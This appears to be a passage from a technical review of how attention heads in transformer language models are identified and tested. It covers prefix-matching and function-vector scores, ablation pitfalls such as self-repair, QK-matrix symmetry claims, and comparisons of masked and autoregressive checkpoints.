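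Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on the circuits of particular models, such as research on induction heads, and that seems right. Nested brackets are a synthetic task, whereas researchers have found many heads with clear patterns in models trained on ordinary text. The results are a reason to test whether such heads matter, but they don't show that the heads are unimportant.

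Earlier tests of this had mixed results, which Wen and colleagues try to reconcile. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in each layer usually wasn't interpretable. Voita and colleagues (2019) continued training a model while penalising it for using many heads, and most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function. However, this training allowed the remaining heads to adapt, unlike in the first experiment, so they may no longer do what they did in the original model.

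### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were also arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model uses. They also criticised the design of some of the earlier experiments.

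A prefix-matching score has the same limitation as the attention weights in that debate. A high score can make the label "induction head" plausible, but we need an intervention to show whether the label is faithful to what the head does.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Large language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model may answer "slow". Many researchers attributed this ability to induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

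They identified induction heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. For function-vector heads, they used a score developed by Todd and colleagues (2024), which takes three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as finding opposites.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much more strongly the model favours the correct answer.

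The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no overlap in seven of the 12 models and only 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

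This correlation affected the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they kept the top induction heads. The two groups mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

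The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector score, which is computed by intervening on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. We should therefore expect the function-vector score to be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. However, Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on different tasks from those they used to test the model, so the result isn't just an artefact of particular tasks.

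The second test also leaves in place the heads that do both, so it can't detect whether they need prefix matching for their few-shot work. The result shows that heads with high induction scores and lower function-vector scores contribute little in larger models, but prefix matching may still contribute through the heads that were left in place.

The ranking was different on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers can both be right about induction heads because they measured different abilities.

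Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may still perform induction alongside something else, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. If so, heads that never had high induction scores should matter less, but removing them hurt accuracy considerably.

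### Comparing a group with random heads from the same layers

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, proposes a way to find the heads behind a behaviour and check that the model needs them. The first step ranks heads without any information about the task. For each head, Xu records its output on many inputs, puts these outputs in a matrix, and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$. The effective number of directions in which the output varies is

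$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The ranking uses the effective number of directions in each head's output. This number is 1 if the head always writes in the same direction, and 22 if its output is spread evenly over 22 directions. Heads rank highly if the number stays high over much of training, which means that what they write depends on the input.

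The second step keeps heads that attend to the positions the task requires. For induction, a head must give the correct token at least 50 times the attention it would get under uniform attention. In the third step, Xu sets the outputs of the whole group to zero, then does the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

In the most detailed test, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on short stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model had to recall later. Four heads in the first layer stood out in the ranking. The table gives the effect of removing them.

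| Heads removed | Accuracy on the code | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| All four | 0.15 | 1.82 |
| The most important of the four | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| Four others in the same layer | 0.85 | 1.80 |

Removing the four comparison heads hurts performance on ordinary text almost as much as removing the selected ones, but it doesn't hurt recall of the code. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for recall in particular. Removing all four selected heads together lowers accuracy by 0.69, which is more than the 0.37 total from removing each one alone.

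Xu also trained the model from five other random seeds, and the ranking picked different heads each time. In one of these models, it picked four heads in the last two layers. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, but removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the original model lowered it to 0.25. Xu concludes that both models use these first-layer heads. However, heads with the same number don't correspond across models trained from different seeds, and the published comparison doesn't include other first-layer heads in the second model. Removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy about as much, but either way the ranking missed heads that mattered.

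The ranking missed more induction heads in Pythia 410M. Eleven heads passed the attention test for induction, and removing them all reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero, but only three of them were in the ranking's top 30. Removing the ranking's top six heads reduced accuracy only to 2.1%, so finding induction heads in this model depends mostly on the attention test.

Xu then removed the heads that passed the attention test in three models with about a billion active parameters. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token.

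| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

All three models rarely predicted the right token even before any heads were removed. On 2,000 test sequences, OLMo went from 20 correct answers before the removal to one after it. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers did nearly three-quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads. The evidence for OLMoE is stronger on ordinary text, where removing the induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

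Random controls can also vary a lot. In a version of the test with a lower attention threshold, removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, an increase Xu couldn't explain. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. A researcher who drew only one random set could have reached very different conclusions about how unusual the selected heads were, depending on the set.

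### Heads with the right pattern that don't help

A follow-up, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), compares each selected group of heads with ten random sets on four tasks, including the John-and-Mary task that Merullo and colleagues used. For that task, Xu selected five likely mover heads, which attend to the correct name, and five likely inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The figures for random heads are means and standard deviations.

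| Model | Mover heads | Random heads | Inhibition heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

In Pythia, the mover heads, which attend to the correct name, contribute to the task, but their effect is only visible once the inhibition heads are removed. The model did slightly better when only the mover heads were removed. Removing the inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points. When Xu removed both groups together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model favoured the wrong name on average.

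Xu describes the effect of OLMo's mover heads as real but distributed. The data don't support much confidence in this claim, because the 17-point loss is less than one standard deviation from the average loss for random heads.

Removing OLMoE's inhibition heads reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy did not change, because the correct name usually still had the higher logit.

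### Induction heads in speech recognition

High prefix-matching scores on random text can also predict which heads matter for speech input. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) studied systems that connect a speech encoder to a language model. Only a small network between the two is trained. It turns audio into vectors that the language model can process like tokens to generate a transcript. To produce the next word, the language model can match the word it has just generated to the corresponding audio and attend to the audio that follows, much as an induction head would in text.

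The researchers stopped the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from attending to the audio. The heads could still attend to text, so this intervention is narrower than removing them. For comparison, the researchers did the same to ten random sets of ten heads from the same layers. The table gives errors per 100 words, with ranges over three training runs of the connecting network.

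| Language model | No heads blocked | Induction heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

Ten heads are about 5% of all the heads in Gemma but less than 2% in the other two models, which may partly explain why Gemma's performance fell most. The random heads are a fairly weak control. Many of them may hardly attend to the audio, in which case blocking them would change little. Blocking other heads that attend to the audio as much as these ten do would be more informative.

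Fedorchenko and Alumäe also blocked each head individually and ranked the heads by how much the model's loss increased. In each model, they compared the top 3% on this ranking with the top 3% for prefix matching. The induction heads made up 33–40% of the most important heads, compared with 4–9% for random heads from the same layers. Prefix matching therefore helps identify the important heads here, but its top 3% leaves out most of them.

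### Why removing a head can mislead

The same study found that the head with the largest effect when blocked alone may not be very important. In Llama, blocking one head in layer 8 raised the error rate to 45–56%, but blocking it along with another head in the same layer gave an error rate of only 3.8–7.2%. The two heads read the same value vectors and write in nearly opposite directions, so each cancels part of the other's output. Blocking only the first leaves the second head's output uncancelled, which seems to cause most of the damage.

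The more familiar error is the opposite one, missing a head because another head does the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance in such cases depends on which other heads are present, so a single number per head can't capture it.

Later parts of a model can also change what they do in response to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation because it encourages backups.

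Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual heads on ordinary text. They started with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit. They then replaced the output with one from an unrelated text and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

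If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better after the replacement.

Some of this repair doesn't involve any other head or MLP layer. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If it divides by $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it,

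$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the direct effect lowers the logit by 0.51, but scaling the original logit up by 2% adds 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

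The choice of replacement affects these results. For one head in Pythia-160M, the researchers examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with one from another text, the final LayerNorm divided by a smaller number on 91% of these tokens. This rose to 99% with the head's average output and 100% with zeros. For another head in the last layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

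Replacing a head's output with zeros can also give a different result from replacing it with its average. If the head writes the same vector on every input, using the average changes nothing, while using zeros removes a constant that later layers may rely on. The average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Xu uses zeros in the first paper and averages in the second, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Yin and Steinhardt report that their main findings hold for zeros, averages and outputs from other heads, which makes those findings more convincing.

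### When scores and ablations agree or disagree

If a group of heads scores highly and removing it damages the behaviour much more than removing comparable heads, the model probably relies on that group for the behaviour. But the heads might contribute through something other than what the score measures. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablation, removing induction heads appeared to cause this kind of damage, but the effect largely disappeared when they kept the function-vector heads. To attribute the damage to prefix matching, a researcher would need to disrupt the heads' matching while leaving their other functions intact.

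If ablating a high-scoring head does not hurt performance, the result is harder to interpret. The head may not be contributing, or other parts of the model may be compensating for its loss. Removing several similar heads at once, or measuring whether later heads' direct effects change after the ablation, can help distinguish these cases. A continuous measure, such as the margin between two logits, is also worth checking because accuracy may stay the same even when the effect is large.

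Conversely, a low-scoring head whose removal causes serious damage often plays a supporting role. Xu also removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of the three larger models, and accuracy on induction fell to between 0% and 0.3%. In Pythia 1B, none of these were among the heads selected for induction. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but a prefix-matching score isn't designed to find them. Removing a low-scoring head could also cause serious damage if it had been cancelling another head's output, as in the speech models.

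A head may be relevant even if it scores low and removing it does no damage. It may be a backup, like some of the heads that Elhelo and Geva found from the weights of GPT-2 small.

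## What besides the objective differs between two checkpoints?

Researchers also measure attention heads to compare models, such as a masked model and an autoregressive one. Two public checkpoints usually differ in many ways besides the training objective. Any of these could have caused a difference between their heads, even though the objective is an obvious explanation.

The QK matrix determines where a head attends. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) argue in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that next-token training makes this matrix directional, with a few columns much larger than the rest, while training with attention to both sides makes it symmetric. If a QK matrix is symmetric, the score between any two positions is the same in both directions.

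### How an objective could shape the QK matrix

The argument starts from the way training changes the matrix. If it would help the model to attend more from position $i$ to position $j$, gradient descent adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to the QK matrix, which raises the score between the two. Over a whole text, the change is

$$\Delta W_{QK} \propto \sum_i \sum_{j \in C_i} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top ,$$

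where $C_i$ is the set of positions that $i$ can attend to. The coefficient $\beta_{ij}$ is positive if more attention to $j$ would improve the prediction at $i$, and negative if it would make the prediction worse.

When attention is bidirectional, a pair of positions can contribute two terms, $\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top$ and $\beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top$. The second outer product is the transpose of the first, so the sum is symmetric if the two coefficients are equal. In an autoregressive model, only the later position can attend to the earlier one, so the pair contributes at most one of these terms.

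Saponati and colleagues assume that the two coefficients are about equal, which is often doubtful. For example, "Angeles" makes it almost certain that the previous word is "Los", but "Los" could also come before "Alamos". In addition, masked training supplies both terms only when the model has to predict both tokens. If training hides 15% of tokens, this happens in only about 8% of the pairs that contribute anything. (Saponati and colleagues count individual terms instead of pairs and estimate about 25% for typical masking rates.) The model sees neither token in the pairs that supply both terms, so its first layer can't learn from them which words go together.

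A more serious problem with the argument for large columns is that its assumptions lead to large rows instead. The columns of $x_i x_j^\top$ are large where the attended vector $x_j$ has large entries, and the rows are large where the attending vector $x_i$ does. If the attending vector is (3, 1) and the attended vector is (1, 1), the product has rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), so one row dominates and the columns are equal. Saponati and colleagues assume that most tokens serve as context more often than as targets, and that the vectors of predicted tokens vary more in some coordinates than in others, while those of context tokens vary equally in all of them. This matches the example, with the predicted token as the attending vector and the context token as the attended one.

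The last step of the printed proof also seems reversed. In the proof, row norms vary more than column norms, and a lemma links greater variation to more large values. This implies that large rows are more common, but the proof concludes that large columns are. It is safer to treat column dominance as an empirical finding than as a proven consequence of next-token training.

### Two scores for a layer

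The symmetry score splits a matrix $M$ into a symmetric part $M_s = \frac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$ and a skew-symmetric part $M_n = \frac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$, and compares their sizes:

$$s = \frac{\lVert M_s \rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_n \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_F^2} .$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2, even though the stated maximum is 1. The factor doesn't change the models' ranking as long as the same formula is used for all of them.

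The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns:

$$d = \frac{\bar r - \bar c}{\bar r + \bar c} .$$

Here $\bar r$ is the sum of the norms of the rows that exceed the average row norm by more than $\gamma$ standard deviations, and $\bar c$ is the same sum for columns. The score is −1 if only columns exceed their threshold, 1 if only rows do, and 0 if neither does.

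Saponati and colleagues define the matrix for a layer as the sum of its heads' QK matrices. No head uses this sum, because each head applies a softmax to its own attention scores. Suppose one head's matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and another's has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Each has a symmetry score of 0, but their sum has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and a score of 1. A layer can therefore have a symmetry score of 1 even if none of its heads is symmetric.

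### The survey of public models

Saponati and colleagues calculated both scores for dozens of public models and took the median over each model's layers. The table lists ten of these models. The last column shows whether the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Masked | 0.77 | −0.79 | No |
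| BERT-base | Masked | 0.51 | −0.08 | No |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 0.47 | −0.06 | No |
| ModernBERT-base | Masked | 0.18 | −0.04 | No |
| GPT-2 | Autoregressive | 0.15 | −0.58 | No |
| Llama 2 7B | Autoregressive | 0.12 | −0.26 | No |
| Llama 2 13B | Autoregressive | 0.17 | −0.15 | No |
| Llama 2 70B | Autoregressive | 0.02 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Autoregressive | 0.03 | −0.17 | Yes |
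| Mistral 7B | Autoregressive | 0.00 | −0.58 | Yes |

Apart from ModernBERT, the masked models in the full tables have symmetry scores between 0.26 and 0.77, while the autoregressive models score between 0.00 and 0.19. ModernBERT, the masked model whose design most resembles that of recent autoregressive models, scores about the same as GPT-2. If the objective alone determined symmetry, ModernBERT should score close to BERT.

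Shared keys also seem to affect the score. The autoregressive models that use grouped-query attention all have a symmetry of 0.03 or less, while those that give each head its own keys score at least 0.07. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because the much smaller MobileLLM 125M also shares keys and scores 0.03. The effect could be real, since one key matrix can't closely match several different query matrices. It could also be a product of the calculation, since the paper doesn't explain how it pairs a smaller set of keys with a larger set of queries. Either way, Llama 2 13B and 70B were both trained to predict the next token, so that objective can't explain why the 70B model scores so much lower.

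The paper doesn't explain how it treats rotary position encoding either. If it multiplies the query and key weights without the rotation, the result describes how strongly each position attends to itself, because the rotation disappears only at a distance of zero. ModernBERT and all the Llama models use rotary encoding, but BERT and GPT-2 don't.

The evidence on directionality is weaker. BERT-tiny has the most dominant columns of any model in the tables, despite being a masked model. Llama 2 13B falls within the range of the masked models. The tables also list Llama 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01 and no explanation of how the two entries differ.

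### The runs behind the causal claim

The survey shows an association between scores and model types, so the causal claim has to rest on the models that Saponati and colleagues trained themselves. They used BERT's 12-layer architecture and three datasets (online comments, Wikipedia and web text). For each dataset, they trained one model to predict masked tokens with attention to both sides, and one to predict the next token with attention restricted to the past. They trained both with the same optimiser settings for 200,000 updates.

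On all three datasets, the masked model became more symmetric and the autoregressive model became more directional. This is much better evidence than the survey, but it comes from only three pairs of models. The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds, and the bands in its plots show variation between layers, not between runs. The agreement across datasets makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show how much the scores would vary from seed to seed.

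A model's starting weights also affect its symmetry, so two masked models with the same data and objective can have different symmetry scores. In another experiment, they started some masked models with identical query and key weights, which makes the QK matrix symmetric. These models lost some symmetry during training but still ended up more symmetric than models with ordinary starting weights.

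Symmetric initialization often sped up training, which Saponati and colleagues present as a practical benefit of their theory. With it, the 12-layer model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on web text, though there was no speed-up on the comments. But they report this test only for masked models. If autoregressive models benefited as much, the speed-up wouldn't be evidence that symmetry suits masked training in particular.

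### Rotating the residual stream

Rotating the whole residual stream can change a model's directionality score without changing its output. A rotation $R$ turns the QK matrix $M$ into $R^\top M R$, which has the same symmetry score.

A calculation with 2 × 2 matrices shows how. Turning the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix} .$$

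The first matrix has one dominant column, while the columns of the second are equally large. Both have a symmetry score of 0. Their directionality scores are also both 0, because the first matrix has a dominant row that offsets its dominant column. Another example changes the score as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} .$$

Before the rotation, only a column stands out and the directionality score is −1. After it, only a row stands out and the score is 1 (for any $\gamma$ below 1). The symmetry score stays at 0.5. The same head could therefore count as fully column-dominant or fully row-dominant, depending on the coordinates.

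These are toy matrices, and Saponati and colleagues don't report rotating a trained model. That test would only require rotating the model's weights and recalculating the score. In a wide model, a random rotation would probably bring the score close to zero.

The large columns may still reveal something about how training arranged the weights, because the coordinates in which a model was trained aren't arbitrary. The Adam optimiser scales the update to each weight separately, and LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. But the columns can't show that autoregressive heads attend differently from masked ones, because a rotation can remove the large columns without changing where any head attends.

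### What else differs between public checkpoints

The following table lists differences that often accompany a difference in objective, and one way each could affect a measurement. The size of these possible effects would need testing.

| Difference | How it could affect a measurement |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | Heads in a masked model can attend forwards, so they can solve the same task with a different pattern |
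| Data | Repetitive text encourages induction heads |
| Tokens seen | A mechanism that forms late may be missing from a model with less training |
| Share of tokens predicted | Two models can read the same text but learn from different numbers of predictions |
| Tokenizer | A word may be one token in one model and three in another, which changes what heads need to combine |
| Position encoding | With rotary encoding, no single QK matrix describes a head |
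| Normalisation | Gains outside the QK matrix can change what a head reads |
| Optimiser | Adam can favour individual coordinates |
| Weight decay | Shrinking the query and key weights can favour products with few strong directions |
| Model quality | A weak model may lack a mechanism that a better model with the same objective would have |

Some of these differences are easy to remove by training new models, but the share of tokens predicted is harder to remove because it is part of the objective. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe a next-token objective that learns from every token and a masked objective that hides 15% of them. On the same text, the next-token model gets almost seven times as many predictions to learn from, so the masked model would have to read almost seven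 times as much text to make the same number. Saponati and colleagues matched the number of updates, so their autoregressive models learned from many more predictions.

### Attention mask or objective?

Most comparisons change the attention mask and the objective together. An ordinary next-token model can't use two-sided attention, because each position could then attend to the token it has to predict. But the mask alone could produce a difference. In the argument about symmetry, for instance, the second term disappears in autoregressive models because the earlier position can't attend to the later one, whatever the model has to predict.

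Encoder–decoder models such as T5 provide some evidence on this. Their encoder attends in both directions and their decoder attends only to the past, but both are trained with the same loss on the same data. Saponati and colleagues found that the encoder was more symmetric than the decoder, but that directionality didn't differ significantly between them. This fits the idea that symmetry depends more on the mask than on the objective. However, the two also differ in function, since the encoder processes the input and the decoder generates the output.

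A researcher can separate architecture from objective more cleanly by varying them independently. Wang and colleagues trained models with over 5 billion parameters in six combinations of the two. A model that cannot attend to later tokens can still learn a masked objective by reading text with some spans missing and then writing out those spans. A model can also use two-sided attention on the first part of a text and predict the rest one token at a time.

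The two factors interacted in Wang and colleagues' results. Straight after pretraining, models with past-only attention and a next-token objective did best on tasks they hadn't trained for. After further training on many tasks, models with two-sided attention on the input and a masked objective did best. Wang and colleagues measured task performance, so their results don't show which factor changes attention heads. But they released their checkpoints, so someone could calculate symmetry scores for each combination.

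### The Ettin suite

Researchers who want matched models may not need to train their own. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, released Ettin, a suite of paired encoders (masked models) and decoders (autoregressive models) in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same architecture, data and training recipe, and differ only in attention mask and objective. The models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the suite includes 236 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can also compare when mechanisms form.

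A shared recipe can still favour one of the models, a particular risk here because Weller and colleagues based theirs on ModernBERT, an encoder. They show that both kinds of model are nonetheless strong for their size. Their 150-million-parameter encoder averages 88.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT. Their largest decoder averages 59.0 on ten other tasks, compared with 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B. Poor training of one model is therefore unlikely to explain a difference within a pair.

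Ettin removes most, but not all, of the differences in the table. The encoders predict 30% of tokens for most of training and 15% in the final phase, while the decoders predict every token. Comparing an encoder with its paired decoder also can't separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the objective. Ettin has one encoder and one decoder at each size, so a difference that appears at all six sizes is more convincing than one that appears at a single size, although the sizes aren't repeats of the same run.

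The models also end up good at different things, despite their matched training. In natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored higher than the decoder with 400 million (89.2 vs. 88.2). Decoders did better on average on generative tasks. A head might therefore be missing from one model because that model is worse at the task the head performs.

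Weller and colleagues also continued training finished models on the other objective. They gave most of them 50 billion additional tokens, about 2.5% of the original amount, and the largest models a third of that. The converted decoders improved at retrieving relevant documents but didn't match the encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the encoder. The converted encoders fell further behind the decoders on generative tasks as size increased, and trailed by more than six points at 1 billion parameters.

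We can't infer everything a model has learned from its current objective. The converted decoder and the original encoder both attend in both directions and predict masked tokens, but their training histories differ. Their final objectives also differ slightly, because the converted decoder predicts each masked token from the position before it, as it did during its original training.

### Comparing a model with its own descendant

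A converted model is useful for studying heads because it starts as an exact copy of its ancestor, with the same architecture, tokenizer and residual stream. Head 5 in layer 10 of the descendant developed from head 5 in layer 10 of the ancestor, so a researcher can compare them directly. This isn't possible for two models that started from different random weights.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used this approach with two autoregressive models that other researchers had converted into masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. The converted models are Dream, which descends from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, which descends from Llama 2 7B.

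The researchers used four tasks. Two depend mainly on earlier text: the John-and-Mary task and completing a year so that it is later than another. The other two depend on the whole sequence: filling a gap in a passage and Countdown, where the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. For each task, the researchers used 500 prompts that both models in a pair got right.

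They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, and kept the top 1,000 connections in each model. The table shows the number of connections kept in both models as a fraction of those kept in either. It also shows the average layer of the important components, weighted by their estimated contributions.

| Task | Models | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
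|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| John and Mary | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
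| Filling a gap | Llama, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the original mechanism when a task depends on earlier text, and the changes in depth support this. On the two tasks that depend on the whole sequence, the important components moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs of models. On the other two tasks, they moved either four to six layers earlier or slightly later. The pattern held even when the researchers kept as few as 50 connections.

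The overlap supports the conclusion less clearly. In Qwen and Dream, it is higher for filling a gap than for the John-and-Mary task. An overlap of 0.193 is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if Qwen had simply received more next-token training. Still, the shared connections seem to matter. Removing them reduced accuracy on the John-and-Mary task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4%.

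The choice of measurement also affects whether the descendants seem more or less specialised. For the John-and-Mary task, Kong and colleagues projected the outputs of important components onto the vocabulary. Names made up 13.2% of the top tokens in Dream and 7.9% in Qwen, which suggests that Dream's components are more specialised in names. But when a name appeared, Qwen's components favoured it much more strongly over other tokens. The researchers emphasise the second result and conclude that the evidence for an answer is more spread out in diffusion models.

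The shared ancestor rules out differences in architecture, initial weights and earlier training as explanations for these changes. But the changes could still come from the descendants' additional training, new data, new objective, new attention mask or different way of producing answers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that these factors changed together, and attribute their results to the conversion as a whole. Comparing models with a shared ancestor can also miss an effect of the objective, because a mechanism that survives conversion might never have formed in a diffusion model trained from scratch.

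### Separating the objective from extra training

To separate the effect of changing the objective from the effect of extra training, a researcher needs a second model trained from the same starting checkpoint, with the original objective, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, used this kind of design with ModernBERT and its French counterpart. They trained one copy of each encoder on medical text with its usual masked objective. They trained another copy on the same data with the same amount of computation, but used next-token prediction and past-only attention for most of the training before returning to masked prediction and two-sided attention.

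The copies that switched did better on medical tasks. In the smaller French model, the copy that switched averaged 61.6, and the one that didn't averaged 58.9. Extra medical training can't explain this difference, because both copies received it. But as in most comparisons, the mask and the objective changed together, and the next-token phase also gave the model many more predictions to learn from.

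Touchent and de la Clergerie also compared the copies' internal activations, using a measure of difference that runs from 0% to 100%. The copies with and without the switch differed by about 56.5%. But two copies that both kept the masked objective and saw the same data in the same order, with different seeds, differed by 49.7%, so not all of the 56.5% can be attributed to the change in objective.

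The effect of the switch was much clearer in the first eight layers, where it was more than nine times the difference between seeds. Freezing these layers during the next-token phase eliminated the improvement on medical tasks, while freezing the middle layers preserved it. The difference in activations remained stable during another 8 billion tokens of masked training, so two checkpoints that both finished as masked models can still differ because one was trained for a time to predict the next token.

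## How can one score be fair to models with different objectives?

The prefix-matching score assumes an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the position before it. A masked model predicts a hidden token at that token's own position, so a head that copies perfectly there can score zero.

Take the sequence A B C D A B C D. An autoregressive model predicts the second C at position 6, where the current token is B, and its induction head attends from there to C at position 3. If we hide the second C from a masked model, it predicts the token at position 7, so its induction head attends from position 7 to position 3. The standard formula instead checks whether position 7 attends to D at position 4. It also doesn't count copying from later text. If we hide the first C instead, a masked model can copy it from position 7, which an autoregressive model can't do.

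For a masked model, let $Q$ be the set of hidden positions and $s(i)$ the position of the same token in the other copy. The equivalent score is

$$PM_{masked} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} A_{i,\,s(i)} .$$

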